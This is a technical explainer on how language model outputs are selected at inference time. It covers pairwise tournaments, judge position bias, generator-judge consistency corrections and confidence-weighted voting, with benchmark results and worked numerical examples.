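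2. **Swiss rounds.** In a Swiss-system tournament, as in chess, players with similar records meet in each round and nobody is eliminated. V1-Infer sorts the candidates by score, starts from the top, and pairs each one with the closest-scoring candidate among the next eight places. If two opponents are equally close, it prefers one that the candidate hasn't met.

Near-equals are paired because a match is most informative when the odds are even. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard description of contests, each candidate i has a strength b_i, and i beats j with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(b_i − b_j)). When the strengths are far apart, the result is predictable and adds little information.

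### A tournament of four programs

Suppose a model writes four programs, P, Q, R and S, and only R is correct. Graded alone, the first three get 10 and S gets 7, so pointwise reranking has to pick among P, Q and R blindly. A tournament with six comparisons might go like this:

| Round | Match | Ratings | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (coverage) | P – Q | 9 – 8 | 1/9 |
| 1 (coverage) | R – S | 9 – 3 | 6/9 |
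| 2 (coverage) | P – R | 4 – 9 | 5/9 |
| 2 (coverage) | Q – S | 7 – 3 | 4/9 |
| 3 (Swiss) | R – Q | 7 – 8 | 1/9 |
| 3 (Swiss) | P – S | 6 – 6 | 0.1 |

After the first round, P and R have a score of 1, and Q and S have 0. Each answer still needs a second comparison, so the model compares P with R, the closest in score, and Q with S. P loses badly to R, and its score falls to (1/9) / (1/9 + 5/9), or 0.17, because this heavy loss outweighs its narrow win in the first round. R stays at 1, Q rises to 0.8 and S stays at 0.

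V1-Infer then starts the Swiss rounds and compares R with Q. Q wins by one point, which lowers R's score only to 11/12, or 0.92, and raises Q's to 5/6, or 0.83. P and S tie and finish with scores of 0.21 and 0.04. V1-Infer returns R, the correct program.

R and Q each won two of their three matches, so counting wins would have tied them, and using their own match as a tiebreaker would have put Q ahead. Weighting wins by margin put R ahead because it won by five and six points and lost to Q by one. This weighting only helps if comparisons with wide margins are correct more often than those with narrow ones.

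### What V1-Infer gained

In the main experiments, the same model generated 16 candidates per problem and judged them. On CodeContests, which has 165 competitive programming problems, GPT-OSS-20B solved 66.1% with pointwise grades and 73.3% with V1-Infer, a difference of 12 problems. Qwen3-4B-Instruct went from 39.4% to 46.1%. On problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), the gains were 10.0 and 6.7 points, which would be only three and two problems on a 30-question contest.

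V1-Infer may judge each candidate several times, so it is fairer to compare methods using equal numbers of queries. With 64 queries, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 33% on programming benchmarks when it wrote 32 programs and graded each once, and 45% when it wrote 16 and made 48 pairwise comparisons. The comparison prompts are longer, though, because each contains two programs.

The gains were greatest on hard problems. LiveCodeBench collects recent programming contest problems, and GPT-OSS-20B solved 40.2% of the hard ones in its sixth version with a single sample. V1-Infer with three comparisons per candidate raised this to 63.9%. It added 15.4 points on medium problems but could add almost nothing on easy ones, where single samples were already right 99.3% of the time. These gains look larger than the ones above because they are measured against one random sample rather than pointwise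 reranking.

Singh and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects. The model wrote eight candidate patches for each. When judging them, it received the report and the proposed changes, but not the rest of the code or the result of running it.

| Method | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| First candidate | 26.3% |
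| Pointwise grades | 28.3% |
| V1-Infer | 33.3% |

Pointwise grading barely improved on taking the first patch, possibly because many patches received the same grade. In all five worked examples that Singh and colleagues print, the pointwise ranking consists mostly of long runs of patches in numerical order (such as 0, 1, 3, 5, 6, 7, then 4, then 2), as one would expect if the software listed tied patches by number. In three of the five, pointwise grading chose the first patch.

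In one example, however, pointwise grading did better than the pairwise tournament. It chose the correct patch, which made a small change to one function. In the tournament, that patch lost to one that altered two files and introduced new errors. Singh and colleagues suggest that an elaborate patch can look more thorough next to a simple one.

On LiveCodeBench, V1-Infer reached 76% with 48 comparisons, beating the best result from recursive self-aggregation, in which the model repeatedly merges several solutions into new ones. Merging can also lose correct solutions, whereas selection leaves the pool intact. The chance that the pool contained at least one correct solution fell over successive rounds of merging. The two methods can be combined. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, having V1-Infer discard half of the pool after every second round of merging raised accuracy to 93.3% and took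 less time than merging alone.

### The order of the two answers

In pairwise judging, the verdict may depend on which answer comes first, a bias that pointwise judging can't have. According to *DIAL* (2026), swapping the two answers can reverse the verdict, and how often it does so varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the effect is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. That is a problem for Swiss rounds, which are designed to pair closely matched answers.

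V1-Infer uses one query per comparison, so each comparison shows the pair in only one order. The published pseudocode puts the higher-ranked candidate of each Swiss pair first. If the software does the same, a preference for one position would consistently help or hurt the higher-ranked candidates instead of averaging out over the rounds.

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) measured position bias by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time, but GPT-5-mini chose it only 32–36% of the time, depending on the benchmark, when it compared solutions by GPT-5.2.

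The direction of the bias isn't constant even for a single judge. On HMMT problems, GPT-5-mini chose the first answer 35% of the time when the solutions came from GPT-5.2 and 68% when they came from the much weaker Qwen3-8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash, judging solutions by Gemini 3.1 Pro, was closer to even, choosing the first answer 43–49% of the time. A fixed correction for each judge would therefore not work.

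Guan and Du instead ask about every pair twice, once in each order, and keep the preference only if both verdicts agree. Otherwise they choose at random. This doubles the number of queries. Kwok and colleagues use fewer queries in the opening phase of their tournament. They place all the candidates in a random ring and compare each with its neighbours, so that every candidate appears once in the first slot and once in the second. This takes N comparisons for N candidates, and a constant preference for one slot cancels out on average.

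Order effects can also be minor. *AgentLens* separated the effect of order from the real difference between two agents, A and B. Let s(A, B) be the margin by which A leads when A comes first, and s(B, A) the margin by which B leads when B comes first. Half of s(A, B) − s(B, A) is A's real advantage, and half of s(A, B) + s(B, A) is the advantage of coming first. If A leads by 3 when first and by 1 when second, then s(A, B) is 3 and s(B, A) is −1, so A is better by 2 and coming first adds 1. In the study's totals, order mattered much less than the difference between the agents.

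### Is it the comparison that helps?

Guan and Du's own method is a knockout tournament among eight candidates. Five prompts decide each match, and each prompt asks about one aspect of the solutions, such as logical soundness or factual accuracy. In one experiment the same model generated and judged the answers. The table compares the tournament with voting and with a pointwise method that uses the same five prompts to approve or reject each answer alone:

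| Generator and judge | Benchmark | Vote | Approvals | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | AIME | 88.0% | 84.7% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | HMMT | 37.6% | 32.3% | 38.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Legal chess moves | 62.7% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | AIME | 53.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | HMMT | 25.8% | 29.0% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | Legal chess moves | 43.7% | 49.0% | 53.3% |

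With the same prompts, comparing answers always beat judging each one alone, but the choice of prompts had just as large an effect. Guan and Du reran the tournament with a general question, "which solution is better?", asked five times per match to keep the budget equal. When GPT-5-mini judged GPT-5.2's answers to AIME problems, accuracy fell from 82.7% to 69.3%, below the 78.0% of the approval method, which judges each answer alone. Across two generators and five benchmarks, the tournament with the general question did worse than the approval method in nine of ten cases.

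The pairing scheme seems to matter less. Singh and colleagues found that V1-Infer with GPT-OSS-20B solved 76.3% of 131 LiveCodeBench problems, against 72.5% with random pairing, a difference of five problems. On the chess task, Guan and Du got 70.0% with a single-elimination tournament, 72.3% when candidates were eliminated after two losses, and 70.3% with Swiss rounds.

Buvanesh and colleagues tested the question more thoroughly, with 128 candidates per problem and 20 repetitions, and found no general advantage for Swiss pairing. Their own method, SCORPIO, splits the candidates into random groups of four and has the judge rate the four candidates in each group together. It repeats this for several rounds and averages each candidate's ratings. On HMMT and a set of puzzles, its best accuracy beat the better of V1-Infer and pointwise grading by 2–7 points. On LiveCodeBench, all three were about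 equal.

Larger groups may partly explain that result, so they also ran SCORPIO with groups of two. At larger budgets, random pairs ranked the candidates at least as accurately as V1-Infer's pairs, on the same LiveCodeBench problems and with the same model that Singh and colleagues had used. This measure covers the order of all the candidates, not only the final choice, so the result doesn't strictly contradict the five-problem difference. But it casts doubt on whether near-ties are the best use of the budget. Judges give less consistent verdicts on close pairs, which offsets some of the extra information those pairs should provide under the Bradley–Terry model.

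### Mistakes that more judging does not correct

Buvanesh and colleagues explain why judging runs into a limit. Take one correct and one wrong answer to the same question, and let p be the chance that the scoring procedure rates the wrong one at least as high. This error splits into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p).

The first part is squared bias, the systematic portion of the error, and the second is variance, the portion due to chance. If p is 0.3, the squared bias is 0.09 and the variance is 0.21.

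Averaging more ratings reduces the role of chance. The probability p of choosing the wrong answer moves towards 0 if the model rates the correct answer higher on average, and towards 1 if it rates the wrong answer higher. Similarly, voting over more samples makes the generator's most likely answer more likely to win, whether or not it is correct.

In experiments with Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, variance kept falling as the judge did more work, but bias levelled off. After 20 rounds of SCORPIO, bias made up 66–87% of the ranking error. Accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below coverage. Selection accuracy also levelled off for a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about 9 points below coverage with eight attempts per task on Terminal-Bench.

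Generating more candidates widens the gap between V1-Infer's accuracy and coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate. When GPT-OSS-20B generated 128 candidates per LiveCodeBench problem instead of 8, accuracy rose slightly, but the gap grew from about 5 points to 11 because the judge failed to rank many of the additional correct answers first.

A different judge can correct some of these errors. When GPT-OSS-20B replaced Qwen3.5-4B as the judge of Qwen's programs, accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose from 57.0% to 71.6%. Most of that gain may reflect a more capable judge. The comparison with Google's Gemma-4-E4B is more informative, because its bias on the same programs was about equal to Qwen's. The two judges still disagreed on 13.9% of the pairs of correct and wrong programs, with Gemma right on 7.7% and Qwen on 6.2%. Some of a model's judging errors are therefore specific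 to that model, and having it judge again will not remove them.

On some benchmarks, judging errors cause very few of the failures. With 16 samples from GPT-5.2 on each of 93 HMMT problems, Guan and Du's tournament failed to select an available correct answer only once. On 53 of the problems, none of the 16 samples was correct.

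## Why a correct answer can be unlikely to be generated

The judge can accept any number of answers, but the generator has to divide a total probability of 1 among them, so each correct answer takes probability from the others. For example, seven elements are correct answers to a request for a noble gas. An equal split would give each only 0.14, and some would have to divide that between two names, such as "helium" and "He". In practice, helium will get far more than oganesson, a synthetic element that few texts mention, although a good judge accepts both.

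A low generator score doesn't mean that the model treats an answer as wrong. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez and colleagues expected a model's score for generating an answer to rise and fall with its score for judging that answer correct. Their example of a mismatch was Gemma-2-2B, which accepts that poodles are mammals but gives "mammal" a low probability after "A poodle is a kind of". "Dog" is also a correct continuation, and a more common one, so it competes with "mammal" for probability. In their 2026 paper, they argue that the raw scores should not generally match, or even correlate linearly, unless one first corrects for this competition.

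### Competing wordings

Different wordings of the same answer also compete for probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this effect. One of its examples asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with options that include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option, and leave so little for "whirlpool bath" that "puddle" scores higher. Similarly, when asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" but "Canada" above "U.S. of A."

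Their correction divides an answer's probability by its probability without the question:

P(y | x) / P(y | neutral prompt).

The neutral prompt is a short phrase such as "the answer is:". A rare wording also has a low probability after this prompt, so dividing by that probability compensates for its rarity. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA. But it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC Easy, another science test. Holtzman and colleagues found many stock phrases among the correct answers there, so common wording was a sign that an answer was correct.

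An experiment tested whether competition between wordings makes correct answers unlikely, using COPA, a test in which a model picks the more likely cause or effect of an event. Normally the model scores two different endings, such as "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because". The experiment reversed the sentences, so that the model scored the same ending, "the bar closed", after each of the two causes. Because both scores were for the same ending, different wordings of an answer couldn't compete for probability. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30 AM" made that answer about 50 times less probable in the original order but barely affected the reversed score.

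The overall results are less clear. Across eight model sizes, reversing the sentences raised accuracy by only 0.7 points on average and lowered it for three models, including the largest. Dividing by the neutral probability raised accuracy by 2.9 points. Reversing may have helped less because the reversed sentences were less natural, or because competition between wordings explains only part of the gain from dividing.

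*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson et al., 2023) shows when competition between synonyms cannot change which option ranks first. If the top two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, all other texts share at most 0.10. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of the runner-up, the runner-up's total would be only 0.45. Competition can change the result only if the leftover probability is at least as large as the top option's lead. This was possible for at most 5% of questions when instruction-tuned models saw the options and two worked examples in the prompt.

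Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the correction always helped when the prompt left out the options, but generally hurt the strongest instruction-tuned models. They also point out that it penalises popular answers. For example, "helium" is the answer to many questions, so it is fairly probable after a neutral prompt, and dividing by that probability lowers its score even when it is correct.

### What a consistent agent would generate

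Rodriguez and colleagues derive a different correction, starting from an imaginary agent that never contradicts itself. The agent is unsure which answers to a question are valid, so it assigns a probability p(S) to each possible set S of valid answers. It might give 0.9 to the set of all seven noble gases and 0.1 to the same set without oganesson. As a judge, it scores an answer by adding up the probabilities of the sets that contain it:

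p_V(y) = Σ_{S containing y} p(S).

Oganesson's score is therefore 0.9. As a generator, the agent only gives answers that it believes valid. If S is the valid set, it gives answer y with probability π(y | S), which is zero for anything outside S and otherwise depends on habits of expression. Its overall probability of generating y is

p_G(y) = Σ_{S containing y} p(S) π(y | S).

When someone requests a wrong answer, the agent chooses only from outside S, with probabilities π′(y | S):

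p_G′(y) = Σ_{S not containing y} p(S) π′(y | S).

Now let u(y) be the average of π(y | S) over the sets that contain y, weighted by belief, and let u′(y) be the average of π′(y | S) over the sets that don't. Then

p_G(y) = p_V(y) × u(y) and p_G′(y) = (1 − p_V(y)) × u′(y).

Dividing one equation by the other and rearranging gives the theorem:

p_V(y) / (1 − p_V(y)) = (p_G(y) / p_G′(y)) × r(y), where r(y) = u′(y) / u(y).

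The left side is the judge's odds that y is correct. The theorem requires p_V to be strictly between 0 and 1, so the agent can't be completely certain about any answer.

By the equation for p_G, a consistent agent's generator score can be much lower than its judge's score but never higher, because u(y) is an average of probabilities and can't exceed 1. If the judge's score for oganesson is 0.9 and the agent names oganesson 1% of the time when it believes that answer is valid, the generator's score is 0.009, with no inconsistency. The model that gave Sydney 0.6 as generator and 0.2 as judge is therefore inconsistent, whatever its habits of expression.

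### A worked example

Suppose someone asks a model what to call a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. In this invented example, the last column assumes that r is 1:

| Answer | p_G | p_G′ | p_G / p_G′ | Implied p_V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 0.70 | 0.05 | 14 | 0.93 |
| Stroke | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Myocardial infarction | 0.05 | 0.002 | 25 | 0.96 |

The generator is three times as likely to produce "stroke", which is wrong, as "myocardial infarction", which is correct. Ranking by the ratio reverses that order because "stroke" is an obvious choice when the prompt asks for a wrong answer, while "myocardial infarction" is improbable under either prompt. The ratio also puts "myocardial infarction" ahead of "heart attack", which does no harm because both are correct. But when the denominator is small, a small change in it can alter the ranking. If p_G′ for "myocardial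 infarction" were 0.004 instead of 0.002, its ratio would fall from 25 to 12.5, below that of "heart attack".

Jacob and colleagues had already used an equivalent contrast in 2023, as the generator's starting policy in the game behind equilibrium ranking. Before rescaling the scores to add up to 1, they compute

P(y | x, correct) / (P(y | x, correct) + P(y | x, incorrect)).

This score equals ρ / (1 + ρ), where ρ is the ratio p_G / p_G′. It rises with ρ, so both rank the answers in the same order. If r is 1, the score is exactly the judge's score in the theorem. On most benchmarks they also divided by the answer's probability after the bare prompt "Answer:", much as Holtzman and colleagues did. If they divided both terms by this probability, it cancels out.

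### When r can be ignored

The factor r compares how readily the agent offers an answer as wrong when it believes the answer is wrong, with how readily it offers the same answer as right when it believes the answer is right. If both depend only on how common the answer is, r is 1. Rodriguez and colleagues assume this, but they concede that r is intractable to estimate even in relatively simple cases.

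For a question with two options and one correct answer, r is 1 because the agent has no choice under either prompt. With four options and one correct answer, the agent still has no choice when giving the right answer, but it can choose among three wrong ones. If it chooses evenly, r is 1/3 for every option, so the ratio overstates each option's odds threefold but still ranks the options correctly. Open questions have far more wrong answers than right ones, so r is probably well below 1, but this affects the ranking only if r differs between candidates.

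The ratio will rank candidates differently from their probability of being correct if some are especially tempting as wrong answers. Suppose an agent believes that Australia's capital is Canberra with probability 0.8, Sydney with 0.15 and Perth with 0.05. When it has to name a wrong city, it picks the more famous of the two wrong ones 90% of the time, and Sydney is the most famous, followed by Canberra and then Perth. It then names Sydney with probability p_G′ = 0.765 and Perth with 0.095. Dividing each city's probability of being the capital by its p_G′ gives 5.7 for Canberra, 0.53 for Perth and 0.20 for Sydney. Canberra still ranks first, but Perth ranks above Sydney, even though the agent considers Sydney three times as likely to be the capital.

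### Asking a model to be wrong

Applying the theorem to a real model requires measuring p_G′ by prompting the model for a wrong answer. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably the least accurate of their three measurements, since developers don't focus on training models to give wrong answers.

*Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark of instructions that conflict with what models learn in training, supports this concern. In its category that asks for deliberately incorrect answers, the English scores out of 100 were 93.9 for o3-mini, 75.3 for GPT-5, 30.8 for GPT-4.1 and 0 for DeepSeek-V3.1. The large Qwen3 model scored 58.4 in its reasoning version and 21.9 in its non-reasoning version. The lower scores are probably more relevant here, because p_G′ is usually the probability of an answer straight after the prompt, without any reasoning first.

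Models also have trouble producing a particular wrong answer. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) described a misconception to a model and asked which option a student with that misconception would choose on a school maths question. GPT-4.1 solved 92.4% of the questions but matched the student's wrong answer only 66.3% of the time. *INSIDE the Student's Mind* (2026) describes a conflict between training models to reason correctly and having them simulate learners' errors.

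More detailed prompts can help. For *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) needed confident wrong answers as training data. Their prompts stated that a true answer would count as a failure, and prohibited hedging and words such as "mistake". They still screened the results, discarding maths solutions that reached the correct number and trivia answers that hinted at being wrong. Screening works for finished texts but can't directly correct a probability. The errors also varied in kind. Qwen2.5-7B's wrong locations for the Eiffel Tower ranged from Madrid to floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

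Not every failure to follow the instruction changes the ranking. Suppose the model ignores the word "incorrect" half the time and answers as if asked for a correct answer. In the medical example, the ratios for heart attack, stroke and myocardial infarction shrink from 14, 0.5 and 25 to 1.87, 0.67 and 1.92, but their order stays the same. In general, if the model ignores the instruction with probability ε, the ratio ρ becomes

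ρ / (1 − ε + ερ),

which still rises with ρ unless ε is 1. If the model always ignores the instruction, every ratio is 1 and the method can't rank anything. Refusals that don't depend on the answer lower p_G′ by the same factor for every candidate, so they don't change the order either.

Poorly chosen wrong answers do more damage. If the model responds to the request with absurdities such as "a sandwich", the p_G′ of "stroke" might fall from 0.30 to 0.01. The ratio for "stroke" would then be 15, higher than the 14 for "heart attack".

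### Testing the corrections

Rodriguez and colleagues tested both corrections on models without further training. They had each model score a fixed set of correct and incorrect responses, many of them written by other models. The table shows how often a randomly chosen correct response scored above a randomly chosen incorrect one for the same prompt, where 50% is chance:

| Task | Raw score | Divided by p_G′ | Divided by probability without the question |
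|---|---|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 57.5% | 64.5% | 81.0% |
| Writing Python functions (HumanEval) | 65.7% | 71.1% | 72.9% |
| Naming members of a category | 66.9% | 81.2% | 77.7% |

The correction not backed by a theorem did much better on IFEval, where responses can be several sentences long and short, generic texts tend to get higher raw scores. For one request, to write an email with at least ten placeholders, the raw score ranked correct responses above incorrect ones only 43% of the time, and dividing by the unconditional probability raised this to 85%. On the other two tasks, the corrections' results were closer, and the standard errors are too large to tell which is better.

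Both corrections also generally raised the correlation between the generator's scores and the judge's. On IFEval, it rose from 0.16 to 0.25 with p_G′ and to 0.44 with the unconditional probability. The exception was HumanEval, where the unconditional correction lowered the correlation from 0.34 to 0.22 even though it better separated correct programs from incorrect ones.

Rodriguez and colleagues also designed their HumanEval test to include correct but unlikely programs. They put the variable names of all the correct solutions in capitals, which favours any method that compensates for unusual wording. They didn't test whether either correction improves the answer a model returns.

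No correction can help if the candidate pool lacks a correct answer, and some correct answers are extremely unlikely to be sampled. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes questions for which 1,000 samples contained no correct answer. When the researchers added the correct answer to the pool, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity) sometimes ranked it above every incorrect candidate.

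## Combining both scores in one choice, after or during generation

The generator and the judge can each be right on questions where the other is wrong, so several methods use both scores. The simplest multiplies them and returns the candidate with the highest product:

P(y | x, correct) × P(correct | x, y).

Jacob and colleagues call this mutual information ranking, after an earlier method for machine translation. In the Australian example, Sydney gets 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and Canberra gets 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so Canberra ranks first.

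If the judge is calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct, the product is the probability that the generator produces y and that y is correct. Dividing each product by their total, 0.44, gives the probability of each answer given that the generator has answered correctly, which is 73% for Canberra and 27% for Sydney.

The product keeps the generator's bias toward common wordings because the generator's score is one of its factors. Suppose the judge's scores in the heart attack example equal the ones the theorem implied. The wrong answer "stroke" then gets 0.15 × 0.33 = 0.050, slightly more than the correct but rarer "myocardial infarction", which gets 0.05 × 0.96 = 0.048.

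### Why products are fragile

Reranking by the judge alone depends only on the order of its scores, but a product depends on their ratios. Suppose the judge still scores Canberra higher, but only by 0.6 to 0.5. The products are now 0.24 for Canberra and 0.30 for Sydney. Sydney wins because the generator's score for it is 1.5 times its score for Canberra, while the judge's score for Canberra is only 1.2 times its score for Sydney. Jacob and colleagues identify this as the weakness of such combinations, because model scores are often poorly calibrated and so may not combine meaningfully.

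Raising the judge's score to a power greater than 1 gives it more influence. Cubing the judge's scores gives Sydney 0.6 × 0.5³ = 0.075 and Canberra 0.4 × 0.6³ = 0.086, so Canberra wins. Squaring them leaves Sydney ahead, and choosing a suitable power requires a set of questions with known answers.

The imbalance is worse for long texts. If one solution has 100 more tokens than another, each with probability 0.9, those tokens alone lower its total probability by a factor of almost 40,000. A judge's scores of 0.2 and 0.8 differ only by a factor of four, which is too little to offset that.

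In Jacob and colleagues' tests of LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B on six multiple-choice test sets, the product often improved on the generator, but usually by very little. In eleven of the twelve cases, the product's accuracy was between 1.4 points below and 0.6 points above the generator's. The exception was LLaMA-7B on MMLU, where accuracy rose from 30.4% to 33.1%, but ranking by the judge alone reached 40.4%. On HHH, a set of 200 questions about helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the judge's ranking scored 70.1% with LLaMA-7B and the product 57.9%.

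### A vote weighted by the judge

When a model writes out its reasoning, many texts can lead to the same answer, so a method should combine the scores of all of them. Let p(y) be the probability of generating a whole text y, and s(y) the judge's score for it. The product defines a new distribution over texts,

q(y) = p(y) s(y) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p(y) s(y) over all possible texts. The total probability of an answer a under q is

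Q(a) = (1/Z) Σ_{y ending in a} p(y) s(y).

We can't sum over every possible text, but we can estimate the sum by sampling. If we draw n texts from the generator and assign s(y) to each text y that ends in answer a and zero to the others, the expected average is Σ_{y ending in a} p(y) s(y), which equals Z × Q(a). Z is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Our estimate of the winner under q is therefore the answer whose samples have the highest total score. This technique is called importance sampling.

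Suppose six of ten sampled answers are Sydney and four are Canberra. If the judge scores each Sydney answer 0.2 and each Canberra answer 0.8, Canberra wins by 3.2 to 1.2, although a plain vote would return Sydney. If the scores are 0.5 and 0.6 instead, Sydney wins by 3.0 to 2.4.

The weights leave out the generator's probability, because sampling already accounts for it. Jacob and colleagues still weighted votes on GSM8K by the generator's probability times the judge's score. With 20 samples, LLaMA-7B scored 14.6%, against 14.7% for a plain vote, and LLaMA-13B scored 22.5% with both methods. Weighting by the judge's score alone gained LLaMA-7B 0.3 points over the plain vote and did not improve LLaMA-13B's result.

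With two possible answers, let c be the judge's average score for samples with the correct answer and w its average score for samples with the wrong one. Given enough samples, a vote weighted by the judge's scores picks the correct answer if that answer's share of the samples is above w / (c + w), while a plain vote requires a share above 50%. The weighted threshold is 20% if the average scores are 0.8 and 0.2, and about 45% if they are 0.6 and 0.5. If the judge gives the wrong answer a higher average score, the threshold rises above 50%, and weighting gets some questions wrong that a plain vote would get right.

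*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) proves a similar result for weights that don't come from a judge. Its method cuts each solution short, has the model complete it again several times, and gives more weight to answers that recur more often. The new completions can also produce answers missing from the original samples.

### When one sample decides the vote

A weighted vote becomes a plain vote if all the scores are equal. It becomes best-of-N if every sample has a different answer, or if one score is larger than all the others combined.

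Weighting by odds instead of shares can change which answer wins. Suppose nine sampled answers are Canberra, each with a 0.90 share for "correct" from the judge, and one is Sydney, with a share of 0.99. With shares as weights, Canberra wins by 8.1 to 0.99. With odds as weights, Sydney wins by 99 to 81.

Cheng and colleagues saw this problem when they weighted each text's vote by its probability raised to the fourth power, a score that doesn't use the judge. A text twice as probable as another gets 16 times its weight. On an untuned base model, voting with these weights collapsed because one high-scoring text could outweigh all the others.

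*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) controls the influence of extreme scores with a temperature T. A sample with score c gets a weight proportional to exp(c / T). As T grows, the weights become equal and the method approaches a plain vote. As T approaches zero, it approaches best-of-N. A temperature in between can correct for scores that are too close together. With six Sydney samples at 0.5 and four Canberra samples at 0.6, a temperature of 1 leaves Sydney ahead, but at 0.1 each Canberra vote counts as much as 2.7 Sydney votes, and Canberra wins.

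### Does weighting improve the vote?

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested the method on nine open models of 2 to 123 billion parameters and four benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning. Each model judged its own solutions, and a solution's score was the probability the model gave to the verdict "correct". On average, a plain vote needed 18.6 samples to match the accuracy of a weighted vote over 10. When both used 10 samples, weighting raised accuracy by 1.1% in relative terms, or less than one percentage point for a model that scores 70%.

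Judging takes little compute because the model continues from its own solution. It reads about 20 more tokens and generates one, whereas a solution typically has hundreds. But the method needs some labels, as Taubenfeld and colleagues used a tenth of the questions to choose T. Without this adjustment, 10 weighted samples performed as well as 14.8 plain ones.

Asking models for a 0 or 1 gave the lowest calibration error of four methods but also saved the fewest samples, 10% against 46% for the probability of "correct". Scores affect a vote only if they differ between answers to the same question, and good calibration doesn't guarantee this because it is measured across questions. A model that gives 0.95 to every answer on easy questions and 0.05 to every answer on hard ones can be perfectly calibrated, but its scores won't affect any vote.

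Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore measured how often a correct response scored higher than a wrong one to the same question. When the score was the probability of "correct", this happened 62.3% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Even a weak judge can help a vote, because some of its errors cancel out over many samples.

Selecting a single response loses this benefit. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) describes this problem for a score based on the geometry of the model's internal states. Picking the highest-scoring response worked less well as samples were added, because there were more outliers with abnormally high scores.

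Results on trivia questions in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) show the same difference on a smaller scale. The model had been trained to state its confidence, so this isn't a purely inference-time method. With 16 samples per question on TriviaQA, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One sample | 74.7% |
| Most confident response | 77.8% |
| Plain vote | 78.6% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 79.1% |
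| Coverage | 87.2% |

Weighting recovered only about half a point of the 8.6 points between the plain vote and coverage.

Althoubi found even less benefit from weighting in a larger comparison, with eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark beat the plain vote after correction for multiple comparisons. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, so weighting could not have added as much as one point on average. Within the same model, a high probability for the answer went with correctness when reasoning was off and with error when it was on.

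These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Taubenfeld and colleagues. A relative gain of 1% may show up in an average over many thousands of questions but be too small to detect in any one of 280 comparisons. The gain in accuracy is small either way, so the stronger case for weighting is that it can reach the same accuracy with fewer samples.

Another option is to exclude unreliable samples. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) ranks solutions by confidence, keeps only a chosen top percentage, and then takes a weighted vote. It warns that keeping very few solutions can produce wrong answers if the model is biased.

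### Judging each step

Weighting finished samples cannot return an answer that none of them contains. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* finds that a lack of correct answers among the samples limits selection in its experiments. Using the judge during generation can change which answers appear.

Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, built an early version of this. The same model generates and judges, with different prompts. A step is one sentence of reasoning or one line of a program, and the search keeps k partial solutions at a time:

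1. Sample n possible next steps for each partial solution.
2. Ask the model whether each step is correct, and use the probability of "correct" as the judge's score.
3. Multiply the solution's running score by P^λ × C^(1−λ), where P is the generator's probability for the step, C is the judge's score and λ sets the balance. Xie and colleagues used λ = 0.5, which gives both equal exponents.
4. Keep k of the n × k extended solutions, either the highest-scoring ones or a random draw that favours high scores.

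With Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, the search raised accuracy on GSM8K from 72.0% to 80.2% when it returned a single solution. Accuracy with only one of the two scores was 74.5% or 77.1%, depending on which was used, so each score added something the other lacked.

However, the search used 27,700 tokens per question, including those the judge read. A plain vote reached 80.4% with 7,400 tokens. Combining the search with voting reached 85.5% but used 550,000 tokens.

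A version that considered two candidate steps instead of 16 used less compute and beat voting on some tasks. With Llama-2-13B, it scored 46.1% on GSM8K, against 41.8% for a vote that used slightly more tokens. It also scored higher on four other arithmetic benchmarks, but 0.4 points lower on two commonsense ones. Commonsense solutions have fewer steps at which the search can intervene, and on those benchmarks the judge's scores barely distinguished correct reasoning from incorrect.

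The judge's scores also depended on details unrelated to correctness. One program correctly calculated how much of a 364-yard skein of yarn two people had used, but it stored the fraction 1/4 as "yarn_mariah". Xie and colleagues attribute its low score to such imperfect variable names.

### Copying promising partial answers

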